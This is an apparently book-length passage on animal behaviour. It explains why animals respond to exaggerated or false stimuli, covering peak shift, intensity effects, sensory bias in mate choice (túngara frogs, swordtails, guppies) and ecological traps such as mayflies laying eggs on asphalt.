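Spence's theory cannot produce a response that keeps rising as the stimulus becomes more extreme. Bell-shaped curves approach zero far from their centres, so the difference between two of them does too. Yet when experimenters vary the loudness of a noise or the brightness of a surface, responding often increases right up to the end of the test range.

In one such experiment, published in 1975, rats earned a reward for responding to noise at one level, either 78 or 87 decibels, but not at the other. In both groups, responding increased from the unrewarded level to the rewarded one and kept increasing beyond it, so rats rewarded at the quieter level responded most to even quieter noise. Tinbergen had seen something similar in 1942 with male grayling butterflies, which pursued a dummy female more often the darker it was.

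Ghirlanda and Enquist proposed that the difference between colour and loudness begins in the sense organs. They describe a stimulus as a list of numbers, one for how strongly it activates each receptor cell. The overlap between two stimuli *a* and *b* is what one gets by multiplying their activations cell by cell and adding up the products:

*a*·*b* = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ.

They then predict that an animal ranks any new stimulus by its overlap with the rewarded stimulus minus its overlap with the unrewarded one.

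If the unrewarded light activates a single receptor to 0.4 and the rewarded light activates it to 0.6, a new light that activates it to a level *a* scores 0.6*a* − 0.4*a*, or 0.2*a*. The rewarded light scores 0.12, and a brighter light at 0.8 scores 0.16. The score has no peak and rises in a straight line until the receptor reaches its maximum of 1, where the score is 0.20. If the dimmer light is the rewarded one, the sign flips and the dimmest light scores highest, which matches the results in rats.

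Colour gives a different result because changing the wavelength of a light does not activate all the receptors more. It activates some more and others less, and the total stays roughly the same. The overlap of two stimuli can also be written as

*a*·*b* = ½(‖*a*‖² + ‖*b*‖² − *d*²),

where ‖*a*‖ and ‖*b*‖ are their intensities and *d* is the distance between them. If intensity is fixed, moving away from the rewarded stimulus can only reduce the overlap with it. A brighter stimulus also lies at a distance from the rewarded one, but its greater intensity more than makes up for that.

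Peak shift along a colour scale needs an unrewarded colour nearby, because the peak moves only if learning not to respond affects some colours more than others. In 1960 Jenkins and Harrison rewarded pigeons for responding to a 1000-hertz tone but not to silence. What the birds learned about silence applied equally to every tone, so it could not shift the peak, and they responded most near 1000 hertz. They responded no more to very distant tones than to silence.

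The theory has known gaps. Pigeons trained on tilted lines produce the same peaked curves as pigeons trained on colours, even though lines at different tilts overlap on the eye only near the centre. Ghirlanda and Enquist suggest that the brain must first process the image into something like angles. They also cannot fully explain blocking, where an animal that has already learned about a light learns less about a tone later paired with it.

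Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, tested the distinction against published evidence on insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, including humans. When a change rearranges a constant amount of stimulation, the response peaks close to familiar stimuli and is not much stronger there than to the familiar stimuli themselves. When the amount of stimulation changes, the response curve often has no peak, and animals respond considerably more strongly to some new stimuli than to any familiar one. They found the same patterns in learned and inherited responses, and no difference in principle between what psychologists call peak shift and what ethologists call supernormality.

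A response curve can look open-ended simply because the test stopped too soon. In one experiment, pigeons learned to tell two light intensities apart. Six of them then saw only three intensities beyond the rewarded one, and two of these birds responded most to the most extreme intensity. Another six saw a wider range, and all six responded most to an intermediate intensity and less to the extremes. The receptor theory can explain why the response stops rising once the receptors are fully active, but it does not by itself explain why the response falls.

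Size is harder to classify than brightness. A larger egg covers more of the retina and activates more receptors, so size probably acts partly as an intensity, which would help explain why gulls kept retrieving ever larger dummies. But enlarging an egg also rearranges the image, because its edges fall on different parts of the retina.

Ghirlanda and Enquist also suggest why ringed plovers preferred a white egg with black spots to their own brown, speckled ones. If the plain, sandy nest background acts as the unrewarded stimulus and the natural egg as the rewarded one, then exaggerating the difference between them means making the egg's light parts lighter and its dark parts darker. They call this explanation provisional because the original experiment did not test other dummy eggs. On their account, plovers should choose a normal egg over a plain one the colour of the nest, and the plain one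 over a dark egg with light speckles. A preference for the dark egg over the plain one would count against the theory, because it would suggest that the birds simply like contrast.

Mate choice gives the intensity idea some indirect support. *Signaling Efficacy Drives the Evolution of Larger Sexual Ornaments by Sexual Selection* cites an earlier review of courtship sounds, which concluded that females whose preference departs from the population average usually prefer more of a trait. Peak shift alone would not predict this, since an unrewarded stimulus can be on either side of the rewarded one. But the paper lists other possible reasons, including that exaggerated males may be easier for females to choose and that large ornaments may burden males less than reduced ones.

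### Hidden preferences in small networks

In 1993 Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak argued that exaggerated preferences might arise in almost any system that recognises things. They used an artificial neural network, a program in which simple units pass signals through connections of adjustable strength. India Environment Portal's *Turning on the sexually fastidious female* describes the set-up, in which the input represented a male bird with a certain tail length and the strength of the output represented the female's response. A procedure that mimicked natural selection changed the connections until the network responded strongly to long tails and weakly to short ones.

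Enquist and Arak reported that such networks also responded strongly to exaggerated tails that were not used in this training. They called these responses hidden preferences, because selection had never acted on them directly. If real animals have them too, a male born with an unusually long tail could benefit without females first evolving a preference for it.

Whether a hidden preference is inevitable depends on how the network receives its input. For example, a network might receive tail length as a single number and multiply it by a fixed weight. If it responds more to a tail of length 5 than to one of length 3, the weight must be positive, so it must respond even more to a tail of length 8.

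The second network has a row of eight cells, and a tail of length 5 switches on the first five. Each active cell adds its own weight to the response. Suppose the weights of the first three cells add up to 0 and those of the fourth and fifth add up to 4. The network then gives 0 for a short tail of length 3 and 4 for a long tail of length 5, as it should. Neither tail switches on cells six to eight, so selection has no effect on their weights. If each of the three is +1, a tail of length 8 gets a response of 7, but if each is −1, the response is 1, much weaker than for the ordinary long tail. Both versions perform identically on every tail in training, so selection does not constrain the response to longer tails, just as it does not constrain one side of Staddon's curve.

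Dawkins and Guilford (1995), in *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?*, objected that one-dimensional networks with a handful of units may not behave like real recognition systems in the ways that matter, and so cannot establish general principles of perception. They also disputed the parallel with peak shift and supernormal stimuli. One mismatch is that a network like the first invented example never reaches a peak, whereas Hanson's pigeons had largely stopped responding by 530 nanometres. Dawkins and Guilford did think that more sophisticated network models were very useful for understanding perception.

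They made a similar complaint about a second model, Enquist and Arak's from 1994, in which networks came to favour symmetrical patterns. They thought this preference might be an artefact of how the model was set up. *Modelling biases and biasing models* examined the same question by extending the symmetry simulation and relaxing its assumptions. It criticised the debate for paying only cursory attention to method. The tail-length result was also fragile, since at least one later simulation evolved a network that was not attracted by supernormal stimuli.

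Ghirlanda (2002), a supporter of simple networks, accepted a good part of the objection to them. He concluded that a model needs inputs based on knowledge of the sense organs to reproduce the effects of intensity. But he also found that several simple models, given realistic inputs, could account for a wide range of results along both intensity and other scales.

In *How training and testing histories affect generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist then tested whether a simple network could reproduce the way peak shift changes with an animal's history, which is harder than producing a preference for something exaggerated. The network reproduced the effects of errorless learning, a training method in which the animal makes almost no mistaken responses to the unrewarded stimulus, and of testing without rewards. These results are better evidence than the tail-length model because they match measurements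 on real animals. They support the claim that a simple network can imitate animal generalisation, which is weaker than the claim that every recognition system must have hidden preferences.

### When people find a rule

People often respond in an open-ended way because they are applying a rule, which has little to do with their receptors. Someone who has noticed that the brighter square always goes with the left-hand key can apply that rule to a square far brighter than any in training, and will be more confident about it than about the training squares. In most human experiments on simple scales, accuracy keeps rising to the ends of the test range.

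Livesey and McLaren made such a rule hard to find. They asked 32 students to sort two greens, one slightly yellower and one slightly bluer, and mixed in an unrelated task with abstract patterns so that nobody could compare the greens directly. By the end of training, the students were right only about two-thirds of the time. Livesey and McLaren then tested them without feedback on 15 hues, from greenish yellow to greenish blue.

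Early in the test, accuracy was highest for hues some way beyond the training colours and lower at the extremes, much as in Hanson's pigeons. As the test went on, the peak disappeared and accuracy rose all the way to the ends of the range. In a second experiment, the early peak and the later change were linked to whether people could describe the difference between the two greens. Seeing the wider range of colours apparently gave people the information they needed to find the rule.

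Testing with extreme stimuli may itself change the response, which complicates every such test. Averaging over the whole session would have combined two different curves. Animals may be less prone to this change. In *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* (2018), Livesey and McLaren note that many laboratory animals seem to respond only to physical similarity, though researchers still disagree about whether animals can use simple relations such as "brighter than".

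### Telling the explanations apart

The explanation affects how serious a mistake can become. In the first invented egg example, where value falls steadily above a size of 100, a bird whose response peaked at 105 and then faded would lose very little, but one whose response kept rising could end up on the egg of size 180, which was worth 20.

| Explanation | Response far beyond the natural range | What should change it |
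|---|---|---|
| One-sided selection | No particular shape | Many generations of contact with oversized objects |
| Peak shift | Falls after a modest displacement | Moving the unrewarded stimulus, or adding one on the other side |
| Intensity | Rises until the receptors are fully active | Making the unrewarded stimulus the more intense of the two |
| A rule | Rises as long as the rule applies | Making the difference hard to notice or describe |

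It helps to start with a wide test range, because a response that falls soon after the natural range rules out a simple intensity effect. We can conclude much less from a response that is still rising at the last test value, as the brightness tests on pigeons showed. A fall can also be misleading if fear hides a growing attraction, as it may have done in the herring gulls.

Ghirlanda and Enquist suggested an experiment that would separate their receptor theory from Spence's more clearly. The animal sees two white lights side by side. In the rewarded display the left light is dim and the right one bright, and in the unrewarded display the reverse is true, so the total light is the same. The experimenter then exaggerates the difference. The receptor theory predicts that responding will keep growing, as if the display were getting brighter, while Spence's bell-shaped gradients predict a peak.

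Evolved responses are harder to test than learned ones, because nobody can rerun the selection that produced them. Ghirlanda and Enquist interpret gulls' liking for unusual egg colours as peak shift away from the colour of the nest background, but a biologist who already knows the preferred colour can usually find something in the bird's surroundings to treat as the unrewarded stimulus. Comparing colonies that nest on differently coloured ground would test whether the preferred egg colour shifts away from the ground colour, as peak shift predicts. One-sided selection could be tested by comparing populations that regularly meet oversized objects with populations that never do. Only the first should have evolved an upper limit on the size they prefer.

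These explanations also allow for signals that look exaggerated to a human but don't work. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers played the begging calls of common cuckoo chicks to barn swallows, which cuckoos rarely use as hosts. They expected the calls to act as a supernormal stimulus and make the parents bring more food. The parents did not bring more, and the males brought less. A cuckoo's call may differ from a swallow chick's in rhythm and pitch as well as in strength. If so, the calls were partly an unfamiliar rearrangement of sound, and Ghirlanda and Enquist's review would predict a weaker response.

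## Mate choice and signals that exploit existing senses

A mating preference, unlike a gull's preference for plaster eggs, can change the next generation because the males that females prefer leave more offspring and pass on the traits that made them attractive. A preference for long tails can therefore lengthen tails over generations, possibly beyond any length that existed when the preference arose.

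In 1982 the biologist Malte Andersson showed that females' preference for a male trait can extend beyond the trait's natural range. Male long-tailed widowbirds in Kenya have tails about half a metre long. Andersson cut some males' tails short and glued the pieces onto other males, making their tails far longer than normal. As controls, he cut some tails and glued them back at their original length, and left other males uncut. The males with lengthened tails attracted the most new nests to their territories.

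The experiment with artificially lengthened widowbird tails is good evidence that a response can persist outside the usual range, and it comes from wild females choosing real mates. But it doesn't show where the preference came from, because females would prefer the lengthened tails under any of several evolutionary histories. Early widowbird females may have liked large or conspicuous males before any male had a long tail. They may have come to prefer long tails because healthier males grew them. Or the tail and the preference may have evolved together through runaway selection, in which the offspring of choosy females and long-tailed males tend to inherit both traits. Peak shift could have added to any of these.

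### Testing which came first

A sensory bias is a preference that exists before the signal that benefits from it. It may have evolved because it helps the animal find food, or it may be a side effect of how the eye or ear works. Sensory exploitation is the evolution of a signal that succeeds because it fits a sensory bias in the receiver. Biologists call such a signal a sensory trap if it imitates a particular thing, such as food, that the receiver responds to for another reason. A male that shakes his legs like passing prey is using a sensory trap. A frog whose call falls where the female's ear is most sensitive also exploits a bias, but the call doesn't imitate anything.

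Biologists do not always distinguish sensory bias from sensory exploitation. Ron (2008), in *The evolution of female mate choice for complex calls in túngara frogs*, treats "sensory bias" as another name for the sensory exploitation hypothesis. Separating the terms is useful because a bias can exist for millions of years without males evolving a signal that fits it.

Sensory exploitation begins with females that already respond to a feature no male has yet. A mutation then gives one male a crude version of the feature, more females approach him, and he leaves more offspring than his rivals, so the feature spreads. In the other main accounts, the preference evolves alongside the signal or after it, either through runaway selection or because the signal indicates which males carry good genes.

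The main test is therefore whether the preference is older than the signal on the family tree. Suppose males of species A have a crest and males of its closest relative, B, do not, yet females of both species prefer a crested male when an experimenter offers one. In the simplest history, the common ancestor gained the preference and A's males later gained the crest, which takes two changes. The common ancestor could also have had both, with B's males later losing the crest while B's females kept the preference. That takes three changes, only one more than the first history, so a biologist would lean only slightly towards the preference being older.

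If males of a more distant relative, species C, also lack crests and its females also prefer them, a history in which the crest is as old as the preference needs a separate loss in C. That raises its total to four changes, compared with two if the preference came first. The conclusion depends on which species researchers have tested and how they think those species are related, and both can change.

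### The túngara frog's extra notes

The male túngara frog, a small frog of the American tropics, has a basic call that is a whine falling from about 1,000 to 400 hertz in roughly 300 milliseconds, according to *Development of Communication Behaviour*. He can follow it with one to seven chucks, much shorter notes with most of their energy above 1,500 hertz. The whine is enough to attract a female, but Ryan (2023) reports in *Sexual Selection and the Animal's Mating Mind* that adding a single chuck makes a male about five times as attractive. Males usually leave the chucks out unless competing with other callers. Frog-eating bats home in on the same calls and also find a call with a chuck about five times as attractive.

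Michael Ryan and Stanley Rand tested a related species whose males never chuck. When they added three túngara chucks to those males' own whine, females preferred it to the whine alone. On the family tree they used, this placed the preference in a common ancestor that lived before chucks evolved. The frog's inner ear may explain this preference. One organ detects low frequencies and another detects high ones. If the whine stimulates only the low-frequency organ, a call with chucks stimulates more of the ear.

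Ron pointed out that this history rested on preference data from only two species in the genus. He ran new tests in western Ecuador on three species whose males do not produce chucks, including the one that Ryan and Rand had used. Each female sat under a funnel midway between two speakers. One speaker played a call of her own species, and the other played the same male's call with one túngara chuck added. Ron then lifted the funnel and counted a choice if she came within 10 centimetres of a speaker.

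Including earlier results, Ron had preference data for half the genus's roughly ten species, plus one species outside it. The preference for calls with chucks appeared in only a quarter of the cases, and tended to occur where males produced chucks. Both the chuck and the preference seemed to have arisen more than once. Ron found no support for the earlier claim of sensory exploitation and concluded that the two had evolved together, as they would under runaway selection or selection for good genes. Extra stimulation of the ear also did not reliably make a call more attractive, which counts against the simple version of the inner-ear explanation.

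However, his tests could easily have missed a weak preference. For most of the analysis, he counted a preference as present only if the result was statistically significant. With 19 females, the smallest number he used, at least 15 had to choose the chuck to reach significance. If 70 per cent of the females in a population truly favoured it, an experiment of that size would miss the preference about seven times in ten. Ron also analysed the raw proportions, which avoids the cut-off, but the samples were no larger. He also added one chuck where Ryan and Rand had added three, so his stimulus may have been weaker.

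An added note can make a male túngara frog's call far more attractive to females, but whether females preferred that note before males made it is now much less certain than many textbook accounts suggest.

### Swords on swordless fish

Males of many swordtail species have a sword, a coloured extension of the lower tail fin that in some species is longer than the rest of the body. Platyfish belong to the same genus, but their males have no sword. In 1990 the biologist Alexandra Basolo attached coloured plastic swords to some male platyfish and transparent ones to others, so that every male carried an attachment. Females preferred the males with coloured swords. According to the family tree biologists accepted at the time, platyfish had split off before the sword evolved, which implied that the preference was older than the sword.

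Later evolutionary trees changed this account. A 2013 study of the whole genus, *Comprehensive phylogenetic analysis of all species of swordtails and platies*, concluded that the sword arose in the ancestor of the genus and that some of its descendants lost it. A 2024 review, *The Genetic Basis Underpinning Sexually Selected Traits across Different Animal Lineages*, reports that platyfish lost the sword several times independently. *Recurrent evolution of small body size and loss of the sword ornament* used whole-genome data to identify another loss, in a northern species that also lost the large body typical of its relatives.

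If that is right, the platyfish result no longer shows whether the preference or the sword came first. Female platyfish may prefer swords because their distant ancestors mated with sworded males, and the preference persisted after males lost their swords. Species outside the genus provide much better evidence, because their ancestors probably never had swords. In 1995 Basolo reported that females of one such fish, from the genus *Priapella*, also preferred males with artificial swords. Other researchers digitally added a sword to videos of male mollies, which are more distant relatives, and female mollies preferred the altered males.

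Ord (2026), in *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation*, concludes from this work that the bias is older than the sword. But he argues that the bias is for large males and was never specific to swords. A sword makes a male look longer without his having to grow a bigger body. Sailfin mollies appear to achieve the same effect with an enormous back fin, and mosquitofish with an enlarged gonopodium, the fin that males use to transfer sperm.

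Ord interprets apparent size as the proxy, which the sword increases using few resources. On this interpretation, the family-tree test is also easier to pass, because a preference for large males is widespread among animals. The sword can be recent even if the preference it exploits is very old. An old preference is not necessarily permanent, since females of some species in the genus do not favour swords.

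### Courtship that looks like food

Courting males of the water mite *Neumania papillator* imitate prey. The female hunts by sitting on a water plant with her front legs raised. She waits for the vibrations of small swimming crustaceans and grabs at whatever causes them. The male walks up and trembles his legs. In 1991 Heather Proctor reported that females often turned towards a trembling male and clutched him as they would prey. The male then deposited packets of sperm near the female.

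Proctor also compared hungry females with well-fed ones. If a female clutches a male because she mistakes him for food, she should do so more readily when she is hungry, and hungry females did. In 1992 Proctor traced the hunting posture and the trembling on a family tree of related mites and found a pattern that fitted sensory exploitation. That test concerns events millions of years ago, whereas experimenters can change hunger directly.

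Guppies may be a similar case, with colour instead of vibration. In many populations, females prefer males with larger or more intensely orange spots. Rodd, Hughes and colleagues (2002), in *A possible non-sexual origin of mate preference*, had noticed that wild guppies in Trinidad crowd around fallen orange fruit, which is rare but rich in sugar and protein. They suspected that the attraction to orange food came before the mate preference. If so, males should also be attracted to orange objects, and the populations most attracted to orange objects should have the strongest preference for orange mates.

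Rodd and colleagues placed painted discs in streams at eight sites and watched each for five minutes. Adult females pecked the orange discs 117 times and the red ones 68 times, but the black, green and yellow discs only 13 times in all. Of 91 pecks by adult males, 88 were at orange or red. The preference also appeared in laboratory fish two generations removed from the wild. The researchers had raised these fish on brown food, then given them food of several colours for at least a week before testing. The fish are therefore unlikely to have learned to associate only orange and red with food.

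Females from a stream called Tripp Trace apparently have no preference for orange males, yet they were strongly attracted to orange discs. This suggests that the taste for orange objects did not arise as a by-product of mate choice.

In the study by Rodd and colleagues, variation in how often females pecked orange discs accounted for 94 per cent of the variation among six populations in females' preference for orange males. Males' pecks accounted for 74 per cent. But the six populations provide only three independent comparisons. They came in pairs from three river systems, and the researchers measured each population against the average for its river system, so the two in a pair always lie equally far above and below that average. With three comparisons, a match as close as the females' would arise by chance about 3 times in 100, compared with the 4 in 10,000 that the paper reports, and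 a match as close as the males' about 14 times in 100.

How often a population's females pecked orange discs was also unrelated to how much orange its males had (the correlation was −0.05). Under the simplest version of sensory exploitation, males should evolve more orange where females like it more. Other pressures may have hidden this relationship. Predators, for example, keep males' spots few and small in some streams, although the laboratory fish all came from streams with few dangerous predators.

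Rodd and colleagues acknowledged that they had not shown the preference to be older than the spots. Tests on the guppy's relatives have had mixed results. Females of two related species preferred males with an orange patch on the back fin, although males of those species are not normally orange. But in another species, whose males do have orange spots, researchers found no evidence that females used them to choose mates.

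### What an old preference leaves unexplained

In 2005 Rebecca Fuller, David Houle and Joseph Travis argued that biologists had been using sensory bias to explain two different things: why males' signals look or sound as they do, and why females have their preferences. The first explanation is that males evolve features that stimulate females' senses. Biologists often mistake evidence for this for evidence that sensory bias explains the preferences.

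They argued that sensory bias explains the preference itself only if natural selection on the senses, for tasks such as finding food, mainly shapes it, and selection through the consequences of mate choice is negligible by comparison. Evolutionary family trees don't test this, because an old preference could have begun in feeding and then changed completely if females who chose certain males had healthier young. The first orange male would still have exploited a feeding bias, but that bias would not explain why females choose orange males today.

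A more direct test would be to breed guppies only for their response to orange food and see whether their mate preferences changed too. Fuller (2009), in *A Test of the Critical Assumption of the Sensory Bias Model*, ran a similar test on simulated neural networks. Selection on food preferences alone changed mate preferences, but the changes were small and inconsistent. When the two preferences evolved jointly, the link between them did not constrain either one. Real brains may link the two tasks more strongly than these networks did, but the simulations show that food and mate preferences don't have to match just because they use the same senses.

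Female guppies' preference for orange males shows some sign of being shaped by both a sensory bias and benefits in mating. In *Carotenoid availability affects the development of a colour-based mate preference*, Grether, Kolluru and colleagues (2005) found that the preference changed with the availability of carotenoids, the food pigments that colour the males' spots. They took this as support for the view that benefits in mating shape a preference, whatever its origin. They also describe the preference as genetically linked to a more general sensory bias, so both explanations could be true.

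### Why a sixth note counts for less than a second

The túngara frog provides an unusually clear measurement of how the reward for exaggeration changes as a signal grows. In 2011 Karin Akre, Ryan and colleagues asked whether females compare the number of chucks in two calls by the difference or by the ratio. Many animals compare quantities by ratio, as *How animals discriminate between stimulus magnitudes*, a 2025 meta-analysis, explains. Psychologists call the pattern Weber's law and write it as

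Δ*I* = *kI*,

where *I* is the size of a stimulus, Δ*I* is the smallest change an animal can detect and *k* is a constant. If *k* were one quarter, for example, an animal could just tell four notes from five, but five and six would seem the same. Preferences usually fade more gradually than that.

| Calls compared | Extra chucks | Ratio | Increase over the shorter call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 100% |
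| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 1.2 | 20% |
| 5 and 10 | 5 | 2.0 | 100% |

If a female túngara frog compared calls by the difference in their number of chucks, she would prefer six chucks to five as strongly as two to one. She would prefer six to five much less strongly if she used the ratio instead. Under the ratio rule, a male would need ten chucks to stand out from a five-chuck rival as clearly as two chucks stand out from one, but males never add more than seven.

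Akre and colleagues played female frogs pairs of calls with the same whine but different numbers of chucks, and recorded what share of them chose the call with more chucks. According to Ryan, who took part in the study, the ratio between the numbers of chucks explained 84 per cent of the variation in the strength of preference, while the difference between them explained only 12 per cent. The figures for frog-eating bats were similar, at 74 and 8 per cent. The bats use the calls to find prey, so comparing by ratio is probably a general feature of brains rather than something that evolved for choosing mates.

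Ryan calls this a cognitive brake on exaggeration. Each extra chuck adds less to a male's attractiveness, but a female who compares by ratio still prefers six chucks to five. Even a tiny gain would favour adding another chuck, so the brake works only if each extra chuck also brings the male some disadvantage.

Predation by bats could be that cost, but in a University of Texas at Austin press release, *Females can place limits on evolution of attractive features in males* (2011), Akre argued that it was unlikely to limit the call because each extra chuck adds less risk than the one before. She concluded that female perception sets the limit. The bat result weakens the case for predation, but a shrinking gain in attractiveness cannot by itself stop males from adding chucks. If the benefit and the risk shrink at the same rate, a male that benefits overall from adding a second chuck should also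 benefit from adding a sixth. A cost that stays the same for every chuck, such as the energy needed to produce it, would eventually outweigh the shrinking benefit.

A second press release, *Research team finds species share perceptual capabilities that affect how communication evolves* (2011), suggests that diminishing returns may also push males towards new kinds of signal. Another chuck adds little to a call that already has five, but a new feature might add a great deal, as the first chuck evidently did.

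The effect may also be weaker in the wild than in the laboratory. *Variation in sexual signals and defensive strategies elicits receiver-dependent shifts in attractiveness* (2025) found that changes in the chucks had no direct influence on the preferences of either females or bats. It suggests that the results differ because earlier experiments had kept out the biting midges that also respond to calling frogs. If so, Akre and colleagues may have correctly measured how females compare two calls in a quiet room, but other cues may matter more at a pond.

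### What the female loses

A signal can exploit a female's senses without harming her. Her choice is an extremal failure only if it leaves her worse off, for instance if she raises fewer young than she would have with another male. Researchers cannot determine this from evolutionary family trees or from counts of females that approach a speaker.

In several of these cases the female may well benefit. The intensity of a male guppy's orange depends on his diet and parasites, so a female drawn to orange may end up with a healthy mate who is good at finding food, even if her taste began with fruit. *The mystery of language evolution* notes that female túngara frogs gain from mating with larger males because these fertilise more eggs. A choosy female therefore has something to gain from the call, though this doesn't show that extra chucks lead her to larger males, since every male can produce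 them.

A sensory trap can benefit the animal that falls for it. Some male fiddler crabs build small hoods or pillars of sand or mud beside their burrows. A female crossing open ground runs towards these structures for safety, whether or not she is looking for a mate. This brings the builder a visitor, but it also reduces the female's exposure to predators and helps her find males faster. Similarly, a hungry female water mite that mistakes a male for prey may miss a meal, but she can still benefit from the encounter if she needs sperm.

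Ord's account of the sword makes a loss to the female more plausible. If larger males father better young, perhaps because only healthy fish grow large, a female who mistakes a sword for extra body length may choose a worse father than she would have without the sword. She does worse when she chooses a small male with a long sword over a larger male with a short one, but if larger males also have longer swords, the sword exaggerates a real difference and she chooses the same mate.

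The widowbird experiment shows how hard it is to measure a female's loss. Andersson decided which males got long tails, so the lengthened tails no longer carried information about the males. A female who nested with one of these males was likely to get an average father for her chicks. She may have missed a better one, but she did not necessarily do worse than if she had picked at random. Andersson counted nests, but comparing how many chicks survived in them would have come closer to measuring the loss.

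A preference can also lead an animal to worse mates and still benefit it overall. Ryan argues in *The Mate Selection Trapdoor*, an essay for the magazine Nautilus, that selection acts on a guppy's attraction to orange in general, including its effect on feeding. Suppose this attraction helps a female find enough fruit to produce 10 per cent more young, but also leads her to males whose young are 4 per cent less likely to survive. She would still have about 6 per cent more surviving young, because 1.10 × 0.96 is about 1.06. Selection would therefore favour the attraction even though it causes her to choose the wrong mate.

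Ryan doubts that preferences of this kind are generally harmful. He compares them to the behaviour of male orchid bees, which sometimes try to mate with flowers. Females are scarce, so although an eager male wastes some effort on orchids, he may miss a real female if he is too cautious.

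## False cues that lower survival, and how animals adjust

A preference that usually helps an animal can harm it when its surroundings change. Newly hatched sea turtles leave the nest at night and find the sea by moving toward the light of the open horizon. On a built-up beach, the lights of buildings can lead them inland, where they are unlikely to survive. Biologists call it an evolutionary trap when a once reliable cue leads an animal to a choice that lowers its survival or reproduction. If the choice is about where to live or breed, they usually call it an ecological trap.

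In *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, Robertson and Hutto (2006) use an imaginary insect-eating bird to explain how such traps form. The bird settles wherever the leaves look fresh and green, because those places usually have plenty of insects later in the season. If foresters spray one patch with insecticide, the leaves look the same but the food is gone, and the bird is as likely to settle there as in an unsprayed patch. Robertson and Hutto call this an equal-preference trap. If the spray also makes the leaves glisten and look greener than normal, the bird will choose the sprayed patch over a good one. Robertson and Hutto call this a severe trap and expect it to do more damage because it draws animals away from better habitat.

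The glistening leaves are an example of extremal Goodhart, since the most extreme greenness occurs only where greenness no longer predicts food as it usually does. The sprayed leaves that look normal are not an example, because the bird sees the same value of the cue as before and only what that value predicts has changed.

### What it takes to show a trap

According to Robertson and Hutto, researchers need to show that animals like the suspect habitat at least as much as the alternatives. They also need to show, using a reasonable measure of survival or reproduction, that the animals do worse there than in the alternatives.

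Robertson and Hutto applied these requirements to 45 papers that claimed to have found an ecological trap, or that other researchers had cited as evidence of one. Only eight had a reasonable measure of preference, and only five met every requirement. Eighteen of the papers mistakenly treated a high density of animals or nests as evidence of preference. A habitat can be crowded because dominant animals have driven weaker ones into it. Better measures of preference are which habitat migrating birds fill first in spring, where the dominant individuals live, and what an animal picks when it has a free choice.

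One of the better cases comes from indigo buntings, small North American songbirds. Researchers cut clearings in a forest, some with more edge than others. Older males, which were also more likely to return the next year, favoured the clearings with more edge. Birds that nested there raised fewer young, presumably because the edges also attracted predators. The researchers measured reproduction directly, which matters because animals can prefer a site without being harmed by it. Female goldeneye ducks, for example, preferred nest sites near the shore and the forest edge but suffered no detectable harm.

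Later studies of this kind have been much larger. Courtois, Garant and colleagues (2021), in *Nonideal nest box selection by tree swallows breeding in farmlands*, used ten years of records from 400 nest boxes in southern Québec to identify which features of a box and its surroundings attracted swallows, then compared those features with the birds' breeding success. Krams, Krama and colleagues (2021), in *Ecological traps*, reported reduced fitness in great tits, which nest in cavities. Robertson and Blumstein (2019) concluded that traps affect a wide range of animals, including important pollinators, and often affect threatened species.

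### Roads that mayflies treat as water

Light reflected from a flat water surface is horizontally polarised, meaning that it vibrates mostly in a horizontal direction. The degree of polarisation ranges from 0 per cent, where light vibrates equally in all directions, to 100 per cent, where it vibrates in only one. Many insects that breed in water find it by detecting this polarisation.

In *Why Do Mayflies Lay Their Eggs en Masse on Dry Asphalt Roads?*, Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998) studied a road beside a creek near Budapest where mayflies laid eggs every year. They placed sheets of different materials on the asphalt and counted landings on a patch ten centimetres square for 30 seconds at a time. In fourteen counts on one May evening, mayflies of one species landed 530 times on shiny black plastic, 10 times on shiny white plastic and 4 times on aluminium foil.

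The black plastic's darkness alone does not explain why it attracted mayflies. A matt black cloth was about as dark, but on another evening the researchers counted 29 landings on the cloth and 651 on the plastic. The plastic polarised light by 55 per cent and the cloth by 9 per cent. When the researchers held the plastic upright, which would have turned the polarisation vertical, the mayflies ignored it. When they moved it slowly and kept it level, the swarm followed. Mayflies looking for somewhere to rest after swarming settled on all the materials about equally, so they preferred black plastic only for mating and egg-laying.

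Light reflected from the dry road was about 31 per cent polarised, and smoother, darker patches attracted the most mayflies. These experiments show clearly that mayflies treat such surfaces as water, but are weaker evidence that they prefer a road to water, because none of the choice tests included water. Robertson and Hutto nevertheless count asphalt as a supernormal stimulus and one of the best-supported traps.

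The road's polarisation is also not extreme compared with that of water in general, which reflects light with a degree of polarisation between 15 and 90 per cent (Fritz, Horváth and colleagues, 2020, *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution*). The creek beside this road was patchy, broken up by ripples, stones and the shade of trees, whereas the road reflected a long, even strip of horizontally polarised light under an open sky. If the road is a supernormal stimulus, that may be because it is more uniform than any creek.

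Kriska and his co-workers inferred the harm instead of measuring it. A female mayfly lays 6,000 to 9,000 eggs in a packet, and they wrote that eggs on asphalt inevitably die. This is a very safe inference for the individual egg, since the young develop in water. But they did not estimate what share of the creek's mayflies laid on the road, or check whether fewer emerged in later years.

*Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo*, a study of a bridge over the Danube, cites a count of 1.5 million mayflies on one lit road surface in one night. Both the lamps and polarised light attracted the insects, so polarisation does not account for all of them. The Danube bridge also hid the river's polarised reflection from females flying upstream, which interrupted their flight.

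Dragonflies provide more direct evidence of harm. Robertson and Hutto describe field experiments by Horváth and colleagues in which dragonflies preferred pools of crude or waste oil even when the experimenters offered suitable water nearby. The oil trapped and killed the adults that landed on it.

The evidence from glass buildings is less complete. Kriska, Malik and colleagues (2008), in *Glass buildings on river banks as “polarized light traps”*, watched caddis flies, another group of insects that breed in water, at two university buildings about 100 metres from the Danube. On five spring days, black panes drew three to seven times as many landings as white ones. In a laboratory test, the insects laid 539 batches of eggs on shiny black plastic and 83 on matt black cloth.

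About two caddis flies every three minutes came into the buildings through a partly open window, could not find the way out, and eventually dried up and died. But mating on a window need not harm a caddis fly if the female then returns to the river. Kriska and colleagues reasoned that females on the river side of the buildings could still return, while those on the far side could not see the water and would die with their eggs. They did not compare survival or egg-laying at the buildings with that at the river.

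### Beetles on beer bottles

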